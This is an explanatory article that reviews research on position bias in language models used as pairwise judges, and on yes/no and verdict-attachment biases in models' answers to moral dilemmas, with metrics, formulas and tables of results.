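*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of order effects. It compared ChatGPT's replies to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model. ChatGPT was also the judge. The prompt told it to score both replies from 1 to 10 and to make sure that their order did not affect its judgment. Vicuna won on 2 questions when its replies came first and on 66 when they came second.

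The table adds a second judge, GPT-4, and a second opponent for Vicuna, the weaker model Alpaca-13B.

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |

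ChatGPT favored the second reply and GPT-4 the first. GPT-4 rarely changed its verdict in comparisons involving Alpaca when the order was swapped, probably because the difference in quality was large. On individual questions, its verdicts were also fairly stable when its scores for the two replies differed by 3 points or more, but often changed when they differed by 1 point or less.

Wang and colleagues recommended averaging the scores from both orders. To keep the number of judgments equal, they compared six judgments in a single order with three in each order. Using both orders raised agreement with the majority of three human annotators from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. These gains amount to between one and three of the 80 questions. Having ChatGPT explain its judgment before giving scores, instead of afterwards, raised agreement more, from 44.4% to 52.6%.

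### How often a coin would flip

Suppose that a judge must choose between texts X and Y. It picks X with probability a when X comes first and with probability b when X comes second. If the two replies are independent, the probability of a flip is

P(flip) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

A judge that picks at random has a = b = ½ and flips on half of the pairs. One that always picks the first text has a = 1 and b = 0 and flips on every pair. If position has no influence, a equals b and the flip rate is 2a(1 − a), which is at most ½. A flip rate clearly above 50% is therefore evidence of a position effect, even without exact repeats.

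In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied this limit to four families of older open-weight judges, which compared replies to 194 prompts. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%. Across all judges, the first reply won 77.8% of the time. A share that high is possible only if nearly all the reversals favored the first reply.

A rate below 50% is harder to interpret because position and chance can produce the same rate. For example, a judge with a = 1 and b = 0.7 flips on 30% of pairs entirely because of position, while one with a = b = 0.82 flips on about 30% entirely by chance. A tester can distinguish the two by sending the same prompts again unchanged or by checking whether the flips favor one position.

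### Consistency and direction

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, measured both, along with random variation, in 15 judges. They used three metrics:

- Repetition stability is the share of identical requests that receive the judge's most common answer, averaged over questions.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the same text wins in both orders.
- Preference fairness shows which position benefits from the inconsistent verdicts. It runs from −1, when the first text always wins, to 1, when the second always does, and 0 means no net preference.

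For two texts, the preference fairness score simplifies to (r − p)/n, where n is the total number of pairs. Here r counts the pairs where the judge picks the text shown second in both orders, and p counts those where it picks the text shown first in both. The score equals the flip rate multiplied by how one-sided the flips are, so it has the same structure as the letter-bias score that Ok and colleagues decomposed. The table shows results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023).

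| Judge | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more consistent than its predecessor when the two texts were swapped, while GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were less consistent than GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o flipped about equally often, but GPT-4 Turbo's flips favored each position almost equally. GPT-4o picked whichever text came first in both orders on about 18% of pairs, and whichever came second on about 6%. Chance explains few of GPT-4o's flips, since it almost always repeated its answer to an identical prompt.

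The direction of the preference also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench but favored the second text on a set of software-development tasks, with a score of 0.22. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of summaries in both orders. The model picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one pair.

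*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that reasoning and frontier judges have less position bias on MT-Bench, with a score of 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The score measures how far the first text's share of wins is from one half. Like RStd, it can be low even when many verdicts flip when the order is swapped.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when the two texts differed more in quality. Part of this relationship results from how they measured quality. They used the judges' own verdicts and counted every inconsistent verdict as a tie, so more inconsistent verdicts push the measured difference closer to zero.

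### What to do with ties

Many testers let the judge declare a tie, so a swap test has four possible outcomes. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports them separately. The example below uses invented numbers.

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same text wins both times | 50 |
| Different texts win | 20 |
| A tie in one order only | 20 |
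| A tie in both orders | 10 |

The flip rate is 20% if the tester divides by all 100 pairs. It is 29% (20 of 70) if the tester includes only decisive pairs, where the judge named a winner in both orders. If a tie in only one order also counts as a change, the rate is 40%. Flip rates for two versions of a judge are comparable only if the tester uses the same rule for both and reports coverage, the share of pairs that were decisive.

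Failed replies can also make position consistency misleading. Of the 15 judges Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest position consistency on the software-development tasks, at 0.92. However, 96% of its judgments had failed, for instance because the reply broke the required format, so Shi and colleagues treat the result as invalid.

### Near-identical stories

In April 2026, Lech Mazur (2026) released a benchmark designed to make the choice between two texts as close as possible. GPT-5.4 had repeatedly shown position bias in Mazur's everyday comparisons, and Mazur wanted to shame AI companies into fixing it. According to *Ingest* (2026), an outside analysis of the published data, the benchmark has 193 pairs of stories. Each pair contains two versions of the same short story, with the same small edit made by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one and by GPT-5.4 in the other. The judges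 did not see the editing request. They rated both stories from 1 to 7 and then answered "1", "2", "tie" or "insufficient".

One pair consists of two versions of a story about a midnight bakery. GPT-5.4, at high reasoning effort, replied "1" in both orders and so chose a different version each time. Across all judges, the flip rate on this pair was 87.5%.

The median flip rate on decisive pairs was 44.8% across the 27 models in the first release and 41.3% across the 36 models in Mazur's later update. The lower median does not show that any model improved, because the set of models changed.

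These rates are close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but the judges were not just guessing, since they picked the first story 63.3% of the time on average. A judge with that average and a 44.8% flip rate, if it never called a tie, would pick whichever story came first in both orders on 36% of pairs and whichever came second in both orders on 9%. Random guessing would produce each result on 25% of pairs. The judges also scored a story 0.26 points higher on average when it came first. Mistral Large 3 was an exception and favored the second story.

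Each model answered only once per order, so its flip rate includes random variation. The highest flip rate in the first release was 66.3%, for GPT-5.4 at high effort. Chance alone cannot explain this rate, because it is well above 50%, the most that random variation would be expected to produce.

A low flip rate can be misleading if the model often declines to pick a winner. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate in the first release, 19.8%, but it named a winner in both orders on only 54.9% of pairs. If it had to choose on the remaining pairs and flipped on half of them, its overall rate would be about 33%. It may have avoided flips mainly by declining to decide the closest cases, which is a reasonable way to judge near-identical stories but doesn't show that order has little effect on the model.

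Successive versions with similar settings show no steady trend. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on 30.2% of decisive pairs, Opus 4.7 on 37.7% and Opus 4.8 on 27.4%. If the versions' results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be nearly 5 points even if all 193 pairs were decisive. The rise from 4.6 to 4.7 could therefore be chance, while the drop from 4.7 to 4.8 is just over two standard errors. DeepSeek's rise from 30.3% for V3.2 to 43.6% for V4 Pro is clearer. Any of these differences could partly reflect how often each version calls a tie, since that affects which pairs count.

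More reasoning did not have a consistent effect either. It lowered the flip rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raised that of GPT-5.4.

### When one text has a real flaw

Flips between near-identical stories may not matter much if neither story is better. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this with 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper. The other is a copy into which Claude Opus 4.6 inserted a flaw, such as an unfair comparison or leaked test data. The typical edit changes only 2% of the text. Based on a sample checked by people with graduate training in machine learning, the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

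The judge sees each pair of proposals in both orders and picks the sounder one each time. Per-order accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs for which both verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first proposal scores 50% on the first measure and 0% on the second. When a judge flips, meaning it picks a different proposal after the order is reversed, exactly one of its two verdicts is right, so the gap between the measures is always half the flip rate. Opus 4.6 scored about 66% per order and 43% in both orders, so it flipped on nearly half of the pairs.

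The next table gives flip rates for the same model families on both tasks. The rates for the research proposals are calculated from the number of pairs that each version judged correctly in only one of the two orders.

| Version | Near-identical stories | Research proposals, one flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.7% | 23.4% |
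| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | – | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30.3% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 14.0% |

A flip rate measured on one judging task is a poor guide to how often a new version will flip on another. GPT-5.4 was the least stable judge in Mazur's first release but one of the most stable on the research proposals. Opus 4.7 flipped half as often as Opus 4.6 on the proposals but no less often on the stories. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much less stable than V3.2 on the stories but about as stable as V3.1 on the proposals.

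Reasoning settings differed between models: Opus 4.5 had a fixed budget, the later Opus versions ran at maximum effort, and GPT-5.4 ran one effort level above GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had also removed pairs that a subset of models solved in both orders. This filter raises flip rates in general and may raise them most for the models in that subset. Each model answered once per order, so the flip rates also include random variation.

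When a model was right in only one order, it was often the order with the sound proposal first. Ebadian and colleagues checked whether these successes were lucky guesses by having Claude Opus 4.7 compare each model's reasoning with a description of the planted flaw. In 92% of Opus 4.6's one-order successes, the reasoning identified the exact flaw and why it mattered. The model could evidently recognize the flaw, yet it chose the flawed proposal when the order changed. In one example, a model called the exclusion of failed cases a red flag in one order and praised it in the other.

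Position also affected judgments that were correct in both orders. When the sound proposal came second, several models reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length. The effect was strongest in the Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4. For Opus 5 and four other models, the reasoning was longer even on pairs where the reported confidence stayed the same, so the extra reasoning does not fully explain why confidence fell. A swap test that records only the winner does not detect these effects.

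More reasoning raised both-orders accuracy in every model with adjustable effort, although the gains shrank at high effort levels. Telling the model that one proposal contained a flaw also helped. Scoring each proposal in a separate prompt removes order effects, but it left every model 4 to 19 points below its per-order accuracy. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least.

### Defect or tie-break?

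When a judge must choose between two equally good texts, picking the first is at least as reasonable as picking at random. It is better if the tester runs a swap test, which presents each pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first text then gives each text one win, which the tester can record as a tie. A judge that picks at random chooses the same text both times on about half of the pairs, which looks like a consistent preference.

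GPT-5.4's results fit the idea that judges use position to break ties, since it relied on position far more with the nearly identical stories than with the proposals, where one text had a flaw. Opus 4.6's results don't fit, because it flipped more often on the proposals than on the stories. Even on the stories, tie-breaking doesn't fully excuse the reliance on position, because the judges could have answered "tie".

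In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to distinguish cases where order breaks a tie from cases where it overrides a real preference. They had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés and between paint colors for a child's room. They called a preference robust if the same option won in both orders at temperature 0. If the winner depended on the order, they repeated the comparison many times at temperature 1, using each order equally often. They called the preference fragile if one option won more than half of these trials, and the model indifferent if each option won half.

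In their illustration, color X is worth 5.0 to the model and color Y 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. At a temperature of 0, the first color always wins, so the model appears indifferent. Adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first color's value makes Y win 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. This reveals the preference for Y that the order effect had hidden.

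Yin and colleagues tested a pair of colors from each of four quality levels on all three models. At a temperature of 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve cases. At a temperature of 1, they had a statistically significant preference for one color in eight of the twelve. With résumés, one candidate in a pair won 1.5 times as often as the other. Position had therefore overridden at least a weak preference in most cases. It is less certain that the preferred option was better, because models can also favor an option for irrelevant reasons. For example, the candidate's name influenced some of the résumé choices.

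Models favored the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though the quality level at which the preference switched varied. GPT-4o mini favored the first color at the two highest quality levels but the first résumé only at the highest. With three options, it sometimes preferred the middle one. The models tested were small and older, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

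Averaging over both orders cancels a constant position bias but cannot recover a preference that position has completely overridden. Awuni and colleagues point out that pairs whose verdict reverses when the order is swapped become ties, so any real preference on those pairs is lost along with the bias.

Close comparisons are common and often decide rankings. Awuni and colleagues found a median gap of only 1.09 percentage points between neighboring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard based on pairwise judging. In Mazur's first release, judges chose the story shown first 63.3% of the time. If a tester used judges with that bias and always placed one of two equally good models first, that model would appear to win by more than 26 points.

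## Separating a model's judgment from its yes-or-no answer

A tester can check a model's moral judgment by reversing the question, much as a swap test checks a judge by swapping the order of two texts. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model contradicts itself if it answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it.

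*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reported this bias towards "no" in most of the models tested. According to 404 Media, the average gap between opposite wordings on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

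The bias may come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had the bias, but the version without that training did not. Neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. This comparison covers only one model family.

The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that models favored "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, although he had expected them to agree too readily, as people often do in surveys. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favor "yes" and others strongly favor "no".

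### Three reasons to answer "no" twice

Suppose a nurse could save several patients by taking medicine from a locked store without permission. A tester asks a model, "Do you approve of taking the medicine? Answer yes or no." The tester then asks, "Do you oppose taking the medicine? Answer yes or no." The model answers "no" both times.

The model might favor the word "no", favor whichever option comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes, regardless of the word used to reject it. In this prompt, "no" is both the last option and the way to reject the proposal, so reversing the question cannot show which of the three tendencies caused the reply.

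*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by changing each feature independently. The experiment used 20 moral dilemmas and ten models: five of Anthropic's Claude models, three of OpenAI's GPT models and two of Google's Gemini models. Most models ran at more than one reasoning setting, which made 23 configurations. Huang collected 1.35 million replies, all at a temperature of 1.

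Nineteen of the dilemmas use the same story texts as Cheung and colleagues' materials. Each offers a choice between following a moral rule and breaking it for the greater good, which Huang calls the cost-benefit course. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

### Scoring a pair of opposite questions

Let p₊ be the probability that a model chooses the cost-benefit course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability that it chooses the same course when "no" stands for it. In the example, taking the medicine is the cost-benefit course, so the "approve" question gives p₊ and the "oppose" question gives p₋. Huang combines them in two scores:

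z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first score, z, estimates the model's stance, from −1 if it always follows the rule to 1 if it always chooses the cost-benefit option. The second, b, measures how much the model's answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" stands for that option.

| Model | p₊ | p₋ | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favors taking the medicine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always replies "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
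| Always replies "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Replies at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Leans both ways | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The model in the last row answers "yes" 80% of the time when asked whether it approves and 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes. Its z of 0.2 indicates a slight preference for taking the medicine, equivalent to choosing it 60% of the time. Its b of 0.4 indicates a stronger bias towards "yes". The share of "yes" replies over the two questions is always (1 + b)/2, which here is 70%.

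This scoring treats "approve" and "oppose" as opposites, but a person with no view on the nurse's choice could honestly answer "no" to both. Huang gives three reasons why neutrality is not the main explanation for the models' pull towards "no". When the models answered in their own words, they committed to one course 97.5% of the time. The pull largely disappeared when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, yet its average b was only 0.01. Neutrality is therefore unlikely to cause the largest biases, though it could still contribute to smaller ones.

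### Splitting the word from its position

To separate the word from its place, Huang asked both questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Call the two values of b d(yes first) and d(no first). Then

position = ½ × [d(yes first) − d(no first)]

word = ½ × [d(yes first) + d(no first)]

A model that always picks the first option replies "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so its two values are 1 and −1, which give a position term of 1 and a word term of 0. A model that always replies "no" has −1 in both orders, so its position term is 0 and its word term is −1. The two terms always add up to d(yes first), the contrast that an ordinary test with reversed questions measures.

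Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had the largest such contrast of all 23 configurations, at −0.91. Its word term was −0.70 and its position term −0.21, so it favored both the word "no" and the option printed last. It replied "no" about 95% of the time in the usual order, "yes or no", where the two preferences add up, and about 74% of the time with "no" printed first, where they partly offset each other.

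These estimates come from the 43% of planned question sets in which every reply was usable. Unusable replies were much more common when "no" came first, so the exact split is less certain than the strong overall lean.

### Replacing the words with letters

The word term still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always expresses that verdict. Huang separated the two with a key that assigns a letter to each verdict, such as "A for yes or B for no". The design varies the verb, the letter assigned to each verdict, and the order in which the prompt lists the verdicts, which gives eight forms. The table shows how four imaginary models, each with a single preference, would reply.

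| Verb | Key | Favors taking the medicine | Prefers the affirmative verdict | Prefers the letter A | Prefers the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | A for yes, B for no | A | A | A | A |
| Approve | B for no, A for yes | A | A | A | B |
| Approve | B for yes, A for no | B | B | A | B |
| Approve | A for no, B for yes | B | B | A | A |
| Oppose | A for yes, B for no | B | A | A | A |
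| Oppose | B for no, A for yes | B | A | A | B |
| Oppose | B for yes, A for no | A | B | A | B |
| Oppose | A for no, B for yes | A | B | A | A |

No two columns are the same, so a tester can estimate all four preferences from the replies. Verdict attachment is the preference for affirming, whatever the question proposes and whichever letter expresses it. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a model that scores 0 affirms and rejects equally often across the eight forms.

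The design separates the model's verdict from the word "yes" in the reply, but not entirely from the word in the prompt, because the key still contains it.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", altered models' responses to moral questions. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Huang therefore repeated the eight forms with other labels, including numerals and plus and minus signs.

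### An audit that ranks two models backwards

The table compares Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that Huang first tested without reasoning.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with letters | +0.04 | +0.42 |

A careful tester might ask both "approve" and "oppose" questions and print the two answers in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 would rank worst in this balanced audit, and Luna would be among the best. But Luna has the most verdict attachment of any configuration, while Sonnet 4.5 has no clear attachment.

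The audit would miss an inconsistency in Luna's letter replies. Averaged over the dilemmas, Luna said that it approved of the cost-benefit course about 57% of the time and that it opposed the same course about 85% of the time. A tester who cleared Luna with yes-or-no questions and then asked only "Do you approve?" with letters for answers would get a result that makes Luna look favorable to a course it opposes on balance.

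Sonnet 4.5 would not be a reliable choice for the lettered test either. On the 11 dilemmas with enough usable replies, it chose B about 70% of the time, regardless of what B meant. A tester could cancel this bias by assigning each letter to each verdict equally often, but would also have to reverse the question to cancel Luna's bias toward a particular verdict.

It is unclear why Luna's attachment does not appear in ordinary yes-or-no questions. Replying "yes" affirms the proposal, so a preference for affirming should raise the word term. A similarly strong preference for the word "no" could cancel this effect. But when Huang used the Chinese words for yes and no as labels, Luna still favored the affirmative verdict (+0.36) and showed almost no preference between the words (+0.02). Another possibility is that the key itself makes Luna more likely to affirm, so the attachment may be partly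 an artifact of the lettered format.

### A different way of reversing the question

Another experiment shows that the method of reversal also matters. Huang rewrote the whole question in the style of Cheung and colleagues instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". "Yes" then meant choosing the cost-benefit option in one version and following the rule in the other. The table shows the results for three models without reasoning.

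| | One verb changed | Whole question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, verdict attachment with letters | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| Luna, word term | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Sonnet 4.5, word term | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, word term | −0.40 | −0.58 |

Luna's verdict attachment shrank to a level that could be due to chance, and a clear lean towards "no" appeared. With these questions, a balanced audit would have flagged Luna after all. The two Claude models leaned towards "no" more strongly than before.

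Random variation is unlikely to explain the change in Luna. When Huang sent Luna identical prompts again 3 to 14 days later, about 14% of the individual answers changed, but the average stance moved by only 0.001. The attachment of +0.42 is therefore a real result for one way of reversing the question, but it does not establish a fixed trait of the model. The bias towards "no" in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 has better support because it appeared with both methods.

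### Three meanings of a result near zero

A small average bias can also reflect the choice of dilemmas, because a mild preference for "yes" or "no" will not change a model's answer when the model strongly favors one side. Answer order similarly has little effect on questions that are easy for the model.

Huang measured how decided each model was by asking it to rate how acceptable each course of action was, rather than to answer yes or no. The prompts took 24 forms and used a scale from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100. The stance θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus that of the alternative, both rescaled to 0–1. If taking the medicine averages 0.7 and not taking it averages 0.4, θ is 0.3.

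Ratings depend on wording too, but the typical spread of θ across equivalent forms was only 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. Huang then fitted a logistic curve that links θ to the yes-or-no replies:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Susceptibility, m, is the distance by which the form shifts the model's stance. A positive m favors "yes" or the first option, and a negative m favors "no" or the last. Decisiveness, s, is the width of the zone in which the model wavers. A small s means that the model switches abruptly from one course to the other.

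The next table gives b for two imaginary models with the same susceptibility, m = 0.1.

| Stance θ | Wavering model (s = 0.2) | Decisive model (s = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | below 0.001 |

On close dilemmas, the form of the question affects the decisive model much more than the other model, but on clear-cut ones the decisive model looks almost unbiased. A test of mostly clear-cut dilemmas would therefore rank the two models differently from a test of mostly close ones.

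Temperature cannot explain the differences in s. Every request ran at the same temperature, yet the fitted values ranged from 0.03 to 0.95.

Huang uses the fits to distinguish three configurations whose overall contrasts were all within 0.04 of zero:

- GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning appears robust. Nearly all the dilemmas were close calls for it, so a word preference had every opportunity to show, but the estimated m was only −0.03.
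- Gemini 3 Flash may have a bias that its firm opinions conceal. Only three dilemmas were close calls. The fit suggests that on an exactly balanced dilemma, its preference for the word "no" would produce a b of about −0.53, partly offset by a preference for the first option.
- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning is unresolved. Its s is 0.03, so it switches so abruptly that these dilemmas reveal little about how it would behave at the tipping point.

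The first conclusion is tentative because the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 mini's m runs from −0.12 to +0.09, which includes a word preference as strong as the one Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−0.11). The fit also covers only word and position, and GPT-5.4 mini had a verdict attachment of +0.22 in the lettered forms. The estimate for Gemini is even less certain, because with only three close dilemmas the data are also compatible with almost no word preference.

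Huang also tested the fitted model on ten new dilemmas. Huang collected ratings of them from Haiku 4.5 with thinking off, used the values already fitted to it to predict its yes-or-no replies, and recorded the predictions before scoring the replies.

| | Average on the original dilemmas | Predicted for the new ones | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word term | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
| Position term | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

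The prediction was more accurate than reusing the old average for the word term, but less accurate for the position term. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed values. The curve helps explain why an average is small, but this test doesn't justify using it to correct the answer to a particular question.

The main results also rest on only 18 independent dilemmas. The 1.35 million requests make the average for each dilemma precise, but estimates across dilemmas remain uncertain. Luna's verdict attachment of +0.42, for example, has a 95% interval from +0.27 to +0.58. The dilemmas are well established, so the models may have seen them in training. Less familiar cases could produce different levels of indecision and therefore different biases.

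### What reasoning repaired

Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not remove every kind of bias. The table shows the results with less and more reasoning. Verdict attachment was measured using letters.

| Model and setting | Contrast with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no thinking | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Sonnet 4.5, 8,000-token budget | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
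| Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
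| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

Thinking removed most of the bias in Sonnet 4.5 and nearly all of it in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, it removed the position preference but not the word preference. Huang collected the maximum-effort replies about two weeks after the others, and found elsewhere that this model's behavior could change while its name stayed the same, so the comparison may partly reflect changes in the model over time.

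GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards "yes" with a low level of reasoning but not without it. In Luna, reasoning hardly changed the overall contrast but reduced verdict attachment by nearly half, so a tester who looked only at the overall contrast would have concluded that reasoning had no effect.

The requested reasoning setting is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of requests and Sonnet 4.6 used none on 96%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. Luna at high effort reasoned on about 80% of the lettered questions but only 38% of the plain yes-or-no questions. This difference may partly explain why Luna's verdict attachment fell but its overall contrast did not.

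A lower average can also occur because the model leans clearly one way on more dilemmas, even if it is just as sensitive on close ones. Thinking shrank Haiku 4.5's word term from −0.40 to −0.28. The fitted m fell by 59%, but s fell by a similar proportion. On an exactly undecided dilemma, b depends only on the ratio of m to s, and the fits imply that b is about −0.50 without thinking and −0.54 with it. The second figure is uncertain because many of the replies with thinking were unanimous, but the fits show no sign that thinking made Haiku less sensitive on the closest cases.

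### Newer versions have different biases

Three successive Claude Sonnet models, all without thinking, show how a single measure can suggest steady progress.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with "yes" printed first | −0.91 | −0.27 | +0.07 |
| Verdict attachment, letters | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.26 |
| Verdict attachment, numerals | −0.13 | 0.00 | +0.25 |
| Verdict attachment, plus and minus | +0.07 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

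The familiar bias towards "no" nearly disappeared, but Sonnet 5 has a verdict attachment with letters and numerals that its predecessors lacked. The attachment disappears with plus and minus signs. Luna's attachment is more general. It appeared with all five label pairs that Huang tested in the full design, at every reasoning setting.

The models did not follow a consistent order by release date or size. Opus 5 is larger and newer than Sonnet 4.6, but without thinking it had a slightly stronger overall contrast, and it chose B over A about two-thirds of the time. Huang notes that researchers studying tag questions, such as those ending in "isn't it?", have reported a trend across generations, but no such trend appears here.

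Twenty of the 23 configurations still had at least one detectable bias after correction for the large number of comparisons. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort, whose largest effects were below 0.06. The detectable biases differ in kind and direction, so subtracting the same amount of "no" bias from every model's answers would make some of them worse.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

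Huang instead removes the answer options, asking the model what it would do and telling it not to reply with yes, no or a letter. A second model then reads the reply and records whether the first model chose the cost-benefit course, the rule-following course or neither.

The model that transcribes the replies is also a judge, and judges can be sensitive to order, but transcribing is much easier than deciding which of two texts is better. Huang had judges from two model families transcribe 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had chosen a course at all, not which one it chose. Reversing the order of the judge's options did not change the course recorded for any of 2,257 replies.

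Deciding whether a reply commits to a course remains harder. Without seeing the judges' labels, Huang read 120 replies chosen for their difficulty and agreed with one judge on 88% of them and with the other on 78% about whether the reply made a commitment. A tester should therefore keep "no clear commitment" as a possible result rather than force every reply into one of the two courses.

High agreement between judges shows that the transcription is reliable, but the reply may still not reflect a stable judgment. Comparing methods gives better evidence of a stable judgment. For the typical configuration, the transcribed choices had a correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas with both the acceptability ratings and z, the stance calculated from balanced yes-or-no questions. Three quite different methods thus ranked the dilemmas similarly, although a correlation does not show that they would put the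 same share of answers on each side.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) also found stable judgments but biased replies in several languages. The models' patterns of judgment across stories agreed whether they replied with a sentence, a letter, or yes or no. Yet with plain questions, every combination of model and language leaned towards "no". The average bias, measured as half the difference between the two wordings, was −0.11, or about −0.22 on Huang's scale. With negative questions, the bias varied widely and sometimes changed direction.

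Balanced yes-or-no questions can show which dilemmas a model rates as more acceptable, even when it is strongly biased toward one word. A tester has more reason to use free text as well when reporting how often a model approves of something, because a single yes-or-no form can shift that figure by tens of percentage points.

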